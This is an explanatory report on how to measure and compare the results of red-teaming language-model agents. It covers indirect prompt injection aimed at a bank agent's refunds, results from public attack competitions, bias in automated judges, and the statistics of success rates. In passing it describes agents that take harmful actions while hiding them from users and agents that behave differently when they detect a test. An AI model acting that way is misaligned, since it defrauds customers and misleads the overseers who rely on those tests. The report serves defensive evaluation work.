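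Both of those studies are from 2025, and automated attackers improve as the models behind them do. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, all the success rates rose. Automated attackers have probably improved relative to human ones since 2025.

There is a good case for using both human and automated attacks, because they miss different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often overlook unnatural-looking inputs that software finds, and that automated attacks don't produce some of the strategies people have invented. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking agents in a simulated bank, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers combined the specialists' attacks with those from two automated methods and replayed them all against six models.

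Specialist knowledge matters most for judging a failure and building on it to find more harmful ones. In *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Slack, Wang and colleagues used automated tests first, then generalist red-teamers, then experts in fields such as medicine. The generalists had the highest success rate, 80%, but the experts, who could build on the earlier successes, produced the most harmful attacks. The study dates from the time of GPT-4, so the 80% figure is only of historical interest. The order still makes sense for the bank, because a script can send test emails that would otherwise take up the payments specialist's afternoon.

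A public competition brings in people the organiser would never have thought to hire. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that this gives a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep changing their methods.

### Incentives

Prizes influence where testers spend their effort. The company Gray Swan ran a public challenge in 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. The rules in *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* allowed participants to score only once for each harmful behaviour on each model, which gave them a reason to move on after a success. The largest share, $86,000, went to the people who broke the most combinations of behaviour and model. Another $25,800 went to whoever was first to break a model on all of a week's new behaviours.

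The organisers also set aside $10,000 for reports of harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. The bank would benefit from doing the same, because otherwise nobody on its red team has a reason to report that the agent turns honest customers away.

Prizes for success are less suitable for estimating a rate. A tester paid per fraudulent refund will abandon a difficult task for an easy one, and the rate will then depend on which tasks the tester dropped. Assigning the tasks, as in *IH-Challenge*, removes most of that problem while keeping the reward for trying hard.

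### Attempts, stopping and records

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts each attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At the bank's 3% success rate per email, a thief who sends 10 emails has a 26% chance of getting at least one fraudulent refund, and one who sends 100 has a 95% chance. The bank should therefore choose a number of attempts that a real thief could make, and report the success rate per attempt and per thief.

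The stopping rule can also distort the measured success rate. Suppose the testers stop as soon as they get a refund, then divide one success by the number of emails sent. If the true rate is 3%, this figure will average about 10.8% over many such exercises, because a success on the first or second email counts as 100% or 50%. Fixing the number of emails in advance avoids this.

A search for unknown failures has no natural limit. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. A sensible rule for the bank is to stop when, say, three days of work have produced no new kind of failure, provided the testers have also tried changing their approach. Counting successful attacks isn't enough, because a tester can keep repeating the same one.

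The testers should log every attempt, including the failures, so that others can calculate the success rate. For each attempt, they should record the full exchange, the agent's actions, the time and the verdict. They should also record the exact version of the model, the bank's instructions to it, its tools and settings, and the instructions to the testers, so that others can repeat the test.

### Two public competitions

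Gray Swan has run two large competitions that show how these choices work in practice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which took place in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on the later one.

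| | 2025 challenge | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

In a 2025 red-team exercise, participants chatted with anonymous agents that had simulated tools and tried to get each one to break a stated rule. For example, they tried to get an agent acting as a medical clerk, with access to patient records, to reveal another patient's file. Programs, language models or both judged the results, and participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person. Every model broke every kind of rule at least once.

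Participants succeeded in 5.7% of direct attacks, in which they talked to the agent, and 27.1% of indirect attacks, in which they planted instructions in something the agent read. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The bank's refund flaw involves an indirect attack aimed at a forbidden action, since a thief wants the agent to act on instructions in an email. The two types of attack used different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

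The later competition covered only indirect attacks on agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

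That double condition substantially lowers the reported rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For a bank, a fraudulent refund is a loss even if the agent's reply mentions it, so the 16% would be the more relevant figure. The two competitions used different models, tasks and definitions, so the similarity of their overall rates, 3.5% and 3.2%, is a coincidence.

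To make the comparison between models fair, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models had a similar number of attackers, but participants could choose which models to attack, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. The researchers give the success rate against tool-using agents as 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval seems too narrow, because many of the attempts came from the same few people reusing their own ideas and so were not independent.

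The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their extra filters. But the 0.5% success rate is an average over weak and strong attackers, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed much more often.

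### Why the 2025 paper reports 12.7%

Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The two rates differ because they use different denominators.

Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 12.7%, which they calculate by dividing successes by "user sessions", but they don't give the number of sessions. Gray Swan (2025) published a table that instead divides each model's successes by its chats. It shows a total of 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%, and no model has a rate above 6.5%. To get 12.7% from 62,137 successes, there would have to be about 489,000 sessions, or one for every 3.7 chats.

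A session in the 2025 paper may be an attempt that a participant sent for judging, which would explain the paper's figure. This is an inference from the later competition, since the paper doesn't define the term any further. Participants in that competition could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 requests for a verdict.

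The 5.7% and 27.1% come from the same table as the 12.7% and presumably use the same denominator. They are not comparable with the later competition's 0.5% to 8.5%, which are rates per chat. If the bank's testers discard unpromising emails before anyone counts them, its 3% won't be comparable with those rates either.

### What finding nothing shows

Suppose the bank fixes its agent, and the testers then send 300 hostile emails without a single success. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1 - p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

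$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If every attack in a red-team exercise fails, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. A 1% success rate isn't very reassuring, since a thief who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

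Even this bound holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 10 emails and made 30 small variations of each. If all the variations of an email succeed or fail together, the bank has in effect made only 10 attempts, and the exact bound is 26%. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, with only slight changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A red team could have made thousands of attempts without trying that template.

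The bound also assumes that the test emails are a fair sample of the ones thieves will send. Nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from, and thieves don't pick theirs at random but keep only the ones that work. For example, the defences that let through 1% of a standard list of attacks then failed against more than 95% of adaptive ones.

An attacker's first success also makes the next one much easier. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked, and on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the model they had originally broken. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate therefore applies while attackers are still searching for a working attack, and once someone finds one, the rate could be 50% or more. The bank's losses will then depend mostly on its refund limits and how quickly the fraud team notices.

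A clean result is still useful if the bank states it narrowly, for example: "Two specialists who could only send email spent a week on this version and got no refunds." Readers can then judge how much the test shows. Claiming that the agent is secure against prompt injection would go far beyond the evidence.

### Would a second team find the same failures?

No published study appears to have compared the findings of two human teams that separately attacked the same AI system. Indirect evidence suggests that teams would agree on which known targets they can break, but would agree less on how to break them and might not agree on unexpected failures.

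The 2025 leaderboard gives some support for the first part. The top five participants each broke 924 combinations of model and behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, there were at most 968 combinations, so any two of these people must have broken at least 880 of the same ones. The rules prohibited sharing successful attacks during the contest. But the organisers had told everyone what to aim for, and these were the best of almost 2,000 people, so the overlap is weak evidence about an ordinary team looking for surprises.

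Whether an exercise finds a particular attack method seems to depend much more on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one participant. Without those four people, the competition might have missed their methods.

Software attackers vary from run to run as well. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs by several models against one unchanging system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o mini did so in only 56%, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Flash-Lite would be better for checking whether a known weakness is still there, and GPT-4o mini for finding out how many ways in exist.

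Researchers have studied repeatability more closely in a related task, using language models to search code for security flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), when the same model ran the same search twice, between 35% and 83% of the confirmed findings from the two runs appeared in both, depending on the model. With two runs each, the models together found 265 underlying flaws, and the best single model found 160 of them. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each search five times. Of the flaws on a reference list that the models found at least once, 85% turned up in every run, but about half of the models' other reports turned up in only one. Some of those other reports may have been false alarms, which would be less likely to recur.

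Repetition helps only with failures that the method can find. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested a code-search tool on an old version of a program in which people later found 21 flaws. Only five of these reached the stage where a language model examined them, so rerunning that stage could not have found the other 16. Similarly, a red team that never thinks of opening a new customer account will miss failures that depend on having one, however often it repeats the exercise.

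If the bank can afford two teams, it can use their overlap to estimate what both missed. Say one team finds 12 distinct failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it found half of all the failures, there are 20 in total:

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The teams should therefore have different backgrounds and tools, and they shouldn't talk until both have finished.

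### When the agent recognises a test

All of these figures are valid only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A capable model might notice that it is in a test, for instance because every customer has a round balance and the refund tool has "sandbox" in its name. If it then takes more care than usual, the measured success rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, because a model that concludes the money is fake may see no harm in paying it out.

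Running more attempts doesn't help if the agent recognises the test. Sending it ten thousand emails gives a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but it may behave differently in real use.

Realism may also have affected the later competition, though for a different reason. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51%, in scenarios that drew on transcripts of real coding sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these transcripts may have looked more like the models' safety training. But the coding agents also had different tools and faced different attacks, so the results don't show how much realism mattered.

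The bank can test for the effect directly by sending the same emails, in random order, to two copies of the agent, one with obvious test accounts and one with accounts modelled on real customers. A clear difference in the success rates would show that the agent reacts to the signs of a test. Equal rates would be weaker evidence, because both copies might have detected the test, or neither.

A better check is to hide some test emails in the live inbox and have a clerk hold every refund before it is paid. The bank would have to restrict the test emails to accounts it controls, so that a successful attack can't expose a real customer's details. If the live agent grants refunds on 3% of these emails and the test copy on none, the bank should distrust the test copy, whatever the cause of the difference.

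## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and comparing the results

The bank's 3% depends on the judge, which is the person, program or model that decided twelve of the 400 emails had succeeded. A different judge could produce a different rate from the same 400 replies.

### Four kinds of judge

The most direct way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check what the system did, as the bank's script does by comparing payments. The agent can't mislead such a script by misreporting its actions, but the script detects only changes in the records it checks. It would miss an agent revealing a customer's address in a reply, because that doesn't change the payment records.

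People can spot such a leak, and researchers usually treat human verdicts as the standard for testing other judges. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree, as the three psychiatrists did over the chatbot responses.

Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same verdict on the same text. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT started with such rules. For example, it checked the output for a password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The password rule is fairly reliable because a leaked password is an exact string, but the "Sorry" rule would record a refusal even if the bank's agent wrote "Sorry for the delay, your refund is on its way" to a thief.

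Many large tests now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric that defines success. Microsoft's testers found that these judges flagged off-topic replies and harmless replies that sounded dangerous, but missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words. Some also gave refusals high harm scores. In an example from Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, a judge marks a polite refusal to help build a bomb as possibly harmful because it mentions a bomb. Microsoft suggests using one model call to detect refusals and another to rate severity.

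A model can also judge from a log of the agent's actions. In *SynChain* (2026), a model judge read the task, the log, the final reply and any files the agent had produced. People who couldn't see its verdicts checked 100 cases and agreed with it on 96 (kappa = 0.91). In the other four, the judge counted a failed attack as a success. The paper reports no significant bias (p = 0.125), but the test it used cannot give a lower p-value with only four disagreements, so the judge may well overcount successes slightly.

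A model judge's accuracy can vary a lot with the kind of attack. *TAMAS* (2025) compared a model judge with human labels on 140 logs from multi-agent systems. The judge matched the human labels perfectly on prompt injection, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and false alarms, fell to 75% on attacks in which agents contradicted one another. An average over all the attacks would not show this difference.

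Automated attacks often need a judge to decide when to stop. Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing agents, uses a lightweight check for this and a separate model for the final verdict. The separation is useful because an attack that runs until a judge rates it successful will sometimes stop when the judge is wrong. If the same judge also gives the final verdict, that mistake counts as a success.

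### Changing only the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the success rates reported by Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that attacks models automatically. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges use rules, such as keyword or pattern matching.

The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. This produced about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges labelled every response. The language model Grok-4.1 then labelled the same responses using a general rubric for attack success, so any difference between the two success rates came from the judging.

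In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses, the threshold the researchers had chosen. In six categories they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. If one judge had guessed at random, they would have disagreed only about half the time, so in the Misleading category they were probably using nearly opposite definitions of success.

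To estimate which judge was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They instructed it to identify the aim of the attack, inspect the response and only then decide whether the attack had succeeded. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time.

The researchers describe this as raising the scanner's accuracy from 72% to 89%, but both figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, so Grok-4.1 was probably the better judge overall. The 89% is less certain, because two language models can share mistakes that a person would not make.

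Replacing some of Garak's rule-based judges with a model worked better than replacing all of them. Garak's own judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. Replacing only the few worst judges raised agreement to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 lowered it to 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. A majority vote of three models did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

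Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the judge, so a reported rate of 40% could mean anything from 7% to 73%. They calculate the margin for each category by subtracting Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 from 100%. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every disagreement moves the rate in the same direction. If Grok-4.1 wrongly flags ten responses and misses ten real successes, the rate doesn't change. The widest margin may be larger than ±33 points, however, because the study's table shows only 59.5% agreement in the Topic category, which gives a margin of about 40 points by the same calculation.

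### Similar accuracy, different success rates

Microsoft has tested PyRIT's judges against responses that people had labelled. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives each judge's accuracy, precision (the share of flagged responses that people also counted as successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge flagged). These figures imply that the test set had 395 responses, of which people counted 191 (48%) as successes. The last two columns of the table also follow from Microsoft's figures.

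| Judge, all using GPT-4o | Accuracy | Real successes caught | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts anything except a refusal | 83% | 96% | 28% | 61% |
| Asks whether the attack met its aim | 81% | 70% | 8% | 38% |
| Asks the same, set up differently | 74% | 55% | 8% | 31% |

The first two judges are almost equally accurate, but the first would give a success rate of 61% and the second 38%. The first flags too many replies, because a reply can be useless to an attacker without being a refusal. The second misses nearly a third of the real successes. A red team looking for unknown failures might prefer the first judge and have a person discard the false alarms. Neither is good enough to estimate a success rate without a correction. GPT-4o is an old model and newer judges are probably better, but a single accuracy figure would still not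 show whether they overcount or undercount successes.

Some PyRIT judges rate harm on a scale from 0 to 1 instead. On violent content, a GPT-4o judge was off by 0.16 on average, and its agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85. On content about exploiting software, its average error was 0.34 and alpha was 0.49. An automatic content filter gave exactly the same scores every time it rated the violent content, but it was less accurate than the GPT-4o judge, with an average error of 0.24.

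### Five ways to give a model a rubric

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether more elaborate instructions make model judges better (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*). The researchers compared five methods on essays, two sets of biology tasks, and 596 responses from HarmBench, a public test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Three people had each marked every HarmBench response 0 or 1, and the researchers added the marks to get a score from 0 to 3.

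The table shows how far the judges' scores were from the human scores on HarmBench, as a share of the whole scale. The range covers five models.

| Method | Average error on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Give the model the original rubric in a single prompt | 10% to 15% |
| Split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 20% to 39% |
| Have a model rewrite the rubric first | 44% to 52% |
| Let software tune the prompt on artificial examples | 12% to 47% |
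| Check each required item in a separate call | Not tested on HarmBench |

The single prompt had the lowest error for every model. Its lowest error, about 10% with GPT-4.1, equals an average of 0.3 points on the 0 to 3 scale. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had almost identical errors of about 44%, which suggests the problem was the rubric rather than the models. Dev and colleagues think the tuning software may have fitted its artificial examples too closely. Checking items separately seemed to help smaller models on one set of biology questions, where some answers had to contain as many as 22 items, but the differences were within the margin of error.

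The researchers also compared the GPT-4.1 judge with a few non-experts. The judge was more accurate on essays and about equally accurate on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They did not make this comparison on HarmBench, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace people in judging attacks. The models were also fairly old and mostly from OpenAI, and none were reasoning models. It would be sensible for the bank to start with the plain rubric and add complexity only if that improves agreement with people on the bank's own replies.

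### How judge error changes a success rate

Suppose the bank is choosing between two agents, and each really fails on 5% of hostile emails. The judge catches 90% of real failures for both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's safe replies and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent often quotes the hostile email before refusing.

Write $a$ for the true failure rate, $t$ for the share of real failures the judge catches, and $f$ for the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. The share of all replies it flags is then

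$$p = t\,a + f\,(1 - a)$$

For the first agent, this is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, or about 9.3%. For the second, it is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1875, or about 18.8%. The second agent appears to fail about twice as often, although the two are equally secure.

False alarms have such a large effect because 95% of the replies are safe, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrong flags. With the first agent's error rates, the judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is higher. Judges with ordinary error rates therefore tend to make very secure systems look worse than they are.

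If the bank knows $t$ and $f$, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5% for the first agent and (0.1875 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 5% for the second. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges.

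In practice, the bank has to estimate the error rates by having people label some replies and checking the judge against them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from those labels. If the judge reads $n$ replies in the main test, and people have labelled $m_0$ other replies as safe and $m_1$ as failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

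$$\frac{1}{t - f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{a^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}}$$

If the judge flagged 37 of the first agent's 400 replies and the bank has 100 labelled replies of each kind, the standard error is about 3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 safe replies, because the estimate of $f$ applies to nearly every reply the judge reads. Labelling 1,000 safe replies would shrink the margin of error from 5.8 points to 3.7, while labelling more failures would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many more of each kind to label. They also adjust the formula slightly, which matters when samples are small.

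The corrected rate can be negative. If the judge flagged only 3% of replies but is assumed to flag 5% of safe ones by mistake, the formula gives −2.4%. Reporting this as 0% is conventional, but a clearly negative result is a sign that the error rates don't fit the agent under test.

### When the correction makes things worse

Labelling is expensive, so the bank might measure the judge's error rates on the first agent and use them for both. The second agent's corrected rate would then be (0.1875 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 16.2%. The correction would increase the apparent difference between the agents from 9.5 to 11.2 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

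*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction formula divides by $t - f$, which measures how well the judge separates failures from safe replies. Dividing by this difference magnifies any mistake in the judge's error rates, especially when the judge is weak. In simulations with a weak judge, using the same error rates for two quite different models gave worse comparisons than making no correction.

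Fiedler found the same problem in real data, where models judged two other models' answers to biology exam questions. One judge's value of $t - f$ was 0.53 for the first model's answers but 0.18 for the second's. In the worst case, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. The data didn't include attacks, but there is no obvious reason why safety judges would avoid this problem.

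Another method avoids estimating $t$ and $f$. People label a random sample of the tested agent's replies. The bank then adjusts the failure rate they find by adding the judge's flag rate on the main test minus its flag rate on the sample. Suppose people find 4 failures in 100 replies and the judge flags 8 of the same 100. If the judge flags 9.25% of the replies in the main test, the estimate is 4 + (9.25 − 8) = 5.25%. The full method, called PPI++, also scales the adjustment to reduce noise. It performed better than the 1978 formula in Fiedler's simulations.

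Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the proportion of failures differs between the labelled replies and the test, a difference that can bias methods like PPI++. Fiedler objects that the formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. The bank can address both problems by labelling a fresh random sample of replies from each agent it wants to compare.

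### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss judge error as part of a broader argument about when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger than another. They treat each success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds under certain conditions. A comparison is sound if these probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each success rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

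Their analogy for the first condition is a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the result wouldn't show that the new drug was better, however many patients took part. A larger sample makes each estimate more precise but doesn't make the two quantities comparable.

Comparisons between kinds of harm often fail because the test prompts are not equally severe. Suppose a model complies with 60% of test prompts about adult content and 20% of those about hate speech. The prompts about adult content may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure happens in use.

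The second condition can fail because of the prompts or the judge. Chu and colleagues' prompts about political activities turned out to be mostly borderline, and their prompts about adult content included requests for tips on using dating apps. Models complied with 31% to 52% of their 160 prompts without any attack. A rate that high could mean the models were unsafe, or that many of the prompts were harmless.

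A judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. But because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same attack with a rule and with a model judge. The rule gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the model judge gave 64% and 36%. They also noticed that their judges often mistook an older model's distinctive way of responding safely, that of Claude 2.1, for a harmful answer.

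Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for tests that aim to produce comparable rates:

1. Define what the test measures and what counts as success.
2. Define the quantities precisely enough to show that comparing them would support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each prompt really would be a failure under that definition.
4. Report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method, and correct for them if they differ.

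These conditions are demanding. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible can ignore most of them, but a bank choosing between two agents can't. The bank's logs matter here too, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that a faulty comparison often can't be repaired afterwards without detailed ones.

### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt, and this choice can affect the result more than any difference between systems. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, so one tester could report 1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same agent.

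Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack many more attempts than the other. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. But their attack generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the established attack generated only one response. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

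Huang and colleagues' attack varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether these settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because more requests had at least a small chance of working. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from trying many times.

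Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as much more sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests unaltered to another Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in Chu's study had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an attack is powerful after 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

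The success rate per goal can't be calculated from the average success rate per attempt. Suppose the bank's testers try 20 kinds of fraud and send 100 emails for each. If 20 of the 2,000 emails succeed, the success rate per email is 1%.

| Where the 20 successes fall | Rate per email | Kinds of fraud that worked |
|---|---|---|
| All on one kind of fraud | 1% | 5% |
| At random across all the emails | 1% | About 63% |
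| One on each kind of fraud | 1% | 100% |

In the first case, the bank may be able to stop nearly all the fraud by fixing one weakness. In the last, every kind of fraud works occasionally, so a general limit on refunds might help more.

Other counting rules include the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals, and the success rate when each goal has its own best attack. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both. Some testers score an attack on the same requests they used to tune it. This is less fair than using new requests, because the attack has already been adjusted to work on the old ones.

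Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 responses from a system that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence of this problem from attacks on four models. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had counted as successful attacks, and reportedly rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that tried up to 10,000 random variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

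The same study tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these responses and found them barely better than chance. One automatic judge had already rated every response in the sample as a successful attack, so the sample lacked obvious refusals, which are the easiest cases, and the four judges may still be useful in general. But the result shows that judges can be unreliable on the responses that determine a success rate. Adding more judges may not help, since on some kinds of request all four agreed and were wrong.

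The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. They also offer a set of 41 kinds of request that judges assess more accurately, at 70% on average. Using only those would make rates more reliable but would leave out harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda. The bank can more easily have a person check the judge's work. If the judge flags 37 of 400 replies, that person can read all 37 in an afternoon and check a random sample of the rest for failures the judge missed.

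### A checklist for reading a published success rate

- What counts as a success? Look for a definition that you could apply to a response yourself. For an agent, check whether success means that it took the harmful action or only that it agreed to.
- Read ten of the prompts, if they are public. Would it be a failure if the system complied?
- What is the denominator? It could be messages, conversations, goals, or only the attempts that testers chose to submit.
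- How many attempts did each goal get, and was one success enough? If so, look for the rate on a single attempt and the result of simply repeating the plain request.
- Who or what was the judge? The answer should include the model, its version and its instructions. Check whether the attack used the same judge to decide when to stop.
- How often is the judge wrong in each direction, on this system and under this attack? An overall accuracy figure doesn't answer this, and neither does agreement with another model.
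- Is the rate higher than the judge's false-alarm rate? A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe replies would be expected to report a 3% success rate for an agent that never fails.
- Does the margin of error include the uncertainty about the judge? Most cover only the number of attempts.
- If the report compares two systems, did both face the same goals, attackers, number of attempts and settings? Using the same judge isn't enough unless someone has checked its errors on each.
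- Can you get the logs? With them, you can choose your own definition of success and count again.

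## Public ratings built from automated tests

Before running its own tests, the bank can look up public ratings of the model it rents. Three of them rely on automated tests, and each uses a different unit. RiskRubric gives a model a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. AILuminate grades a model by comparison with a reference system and measures how far its safety falls under attack. The AI Security Leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak.

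### RiskRubric's score out of 100

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on computer security, launched RiskRubric in September 2025. The Alliance developed the first version with three security companies, including Noma Security, which automated the tests. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes six groups of tests, which the Alliance calls pillars. The table shows each pillar's weight in the first version.

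| Pillar | Weight | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hostile code |
| Reliability | 20% | How much the model's answers vary when a test repeats |
| Privacy | 20% | Requests for personal data and leaks of training data |
| Transparency | 15% | Published data sources, training details and licence |
| Safety | 15% | Whether hostile prompts get past the content filters |
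| Reputation | 5% | The model's history and improvement over time |

The reliability pillar concerns the model's consistency, not the rating's. Each model receives more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 hostile ones. The testing software, which the Alliance calls a scanner, also keeps evidence. For prompt injection, it logs transcripts in which the model ignored its restrictions or revealed its instructions (Reavis, 2025, *RiskRubric*). The bank could learn more from those transcripts than from the letter grade, because it could use them to decide what kind of email to test. Neither Sima nor Reavis gives an error rate for the software's verdicts.

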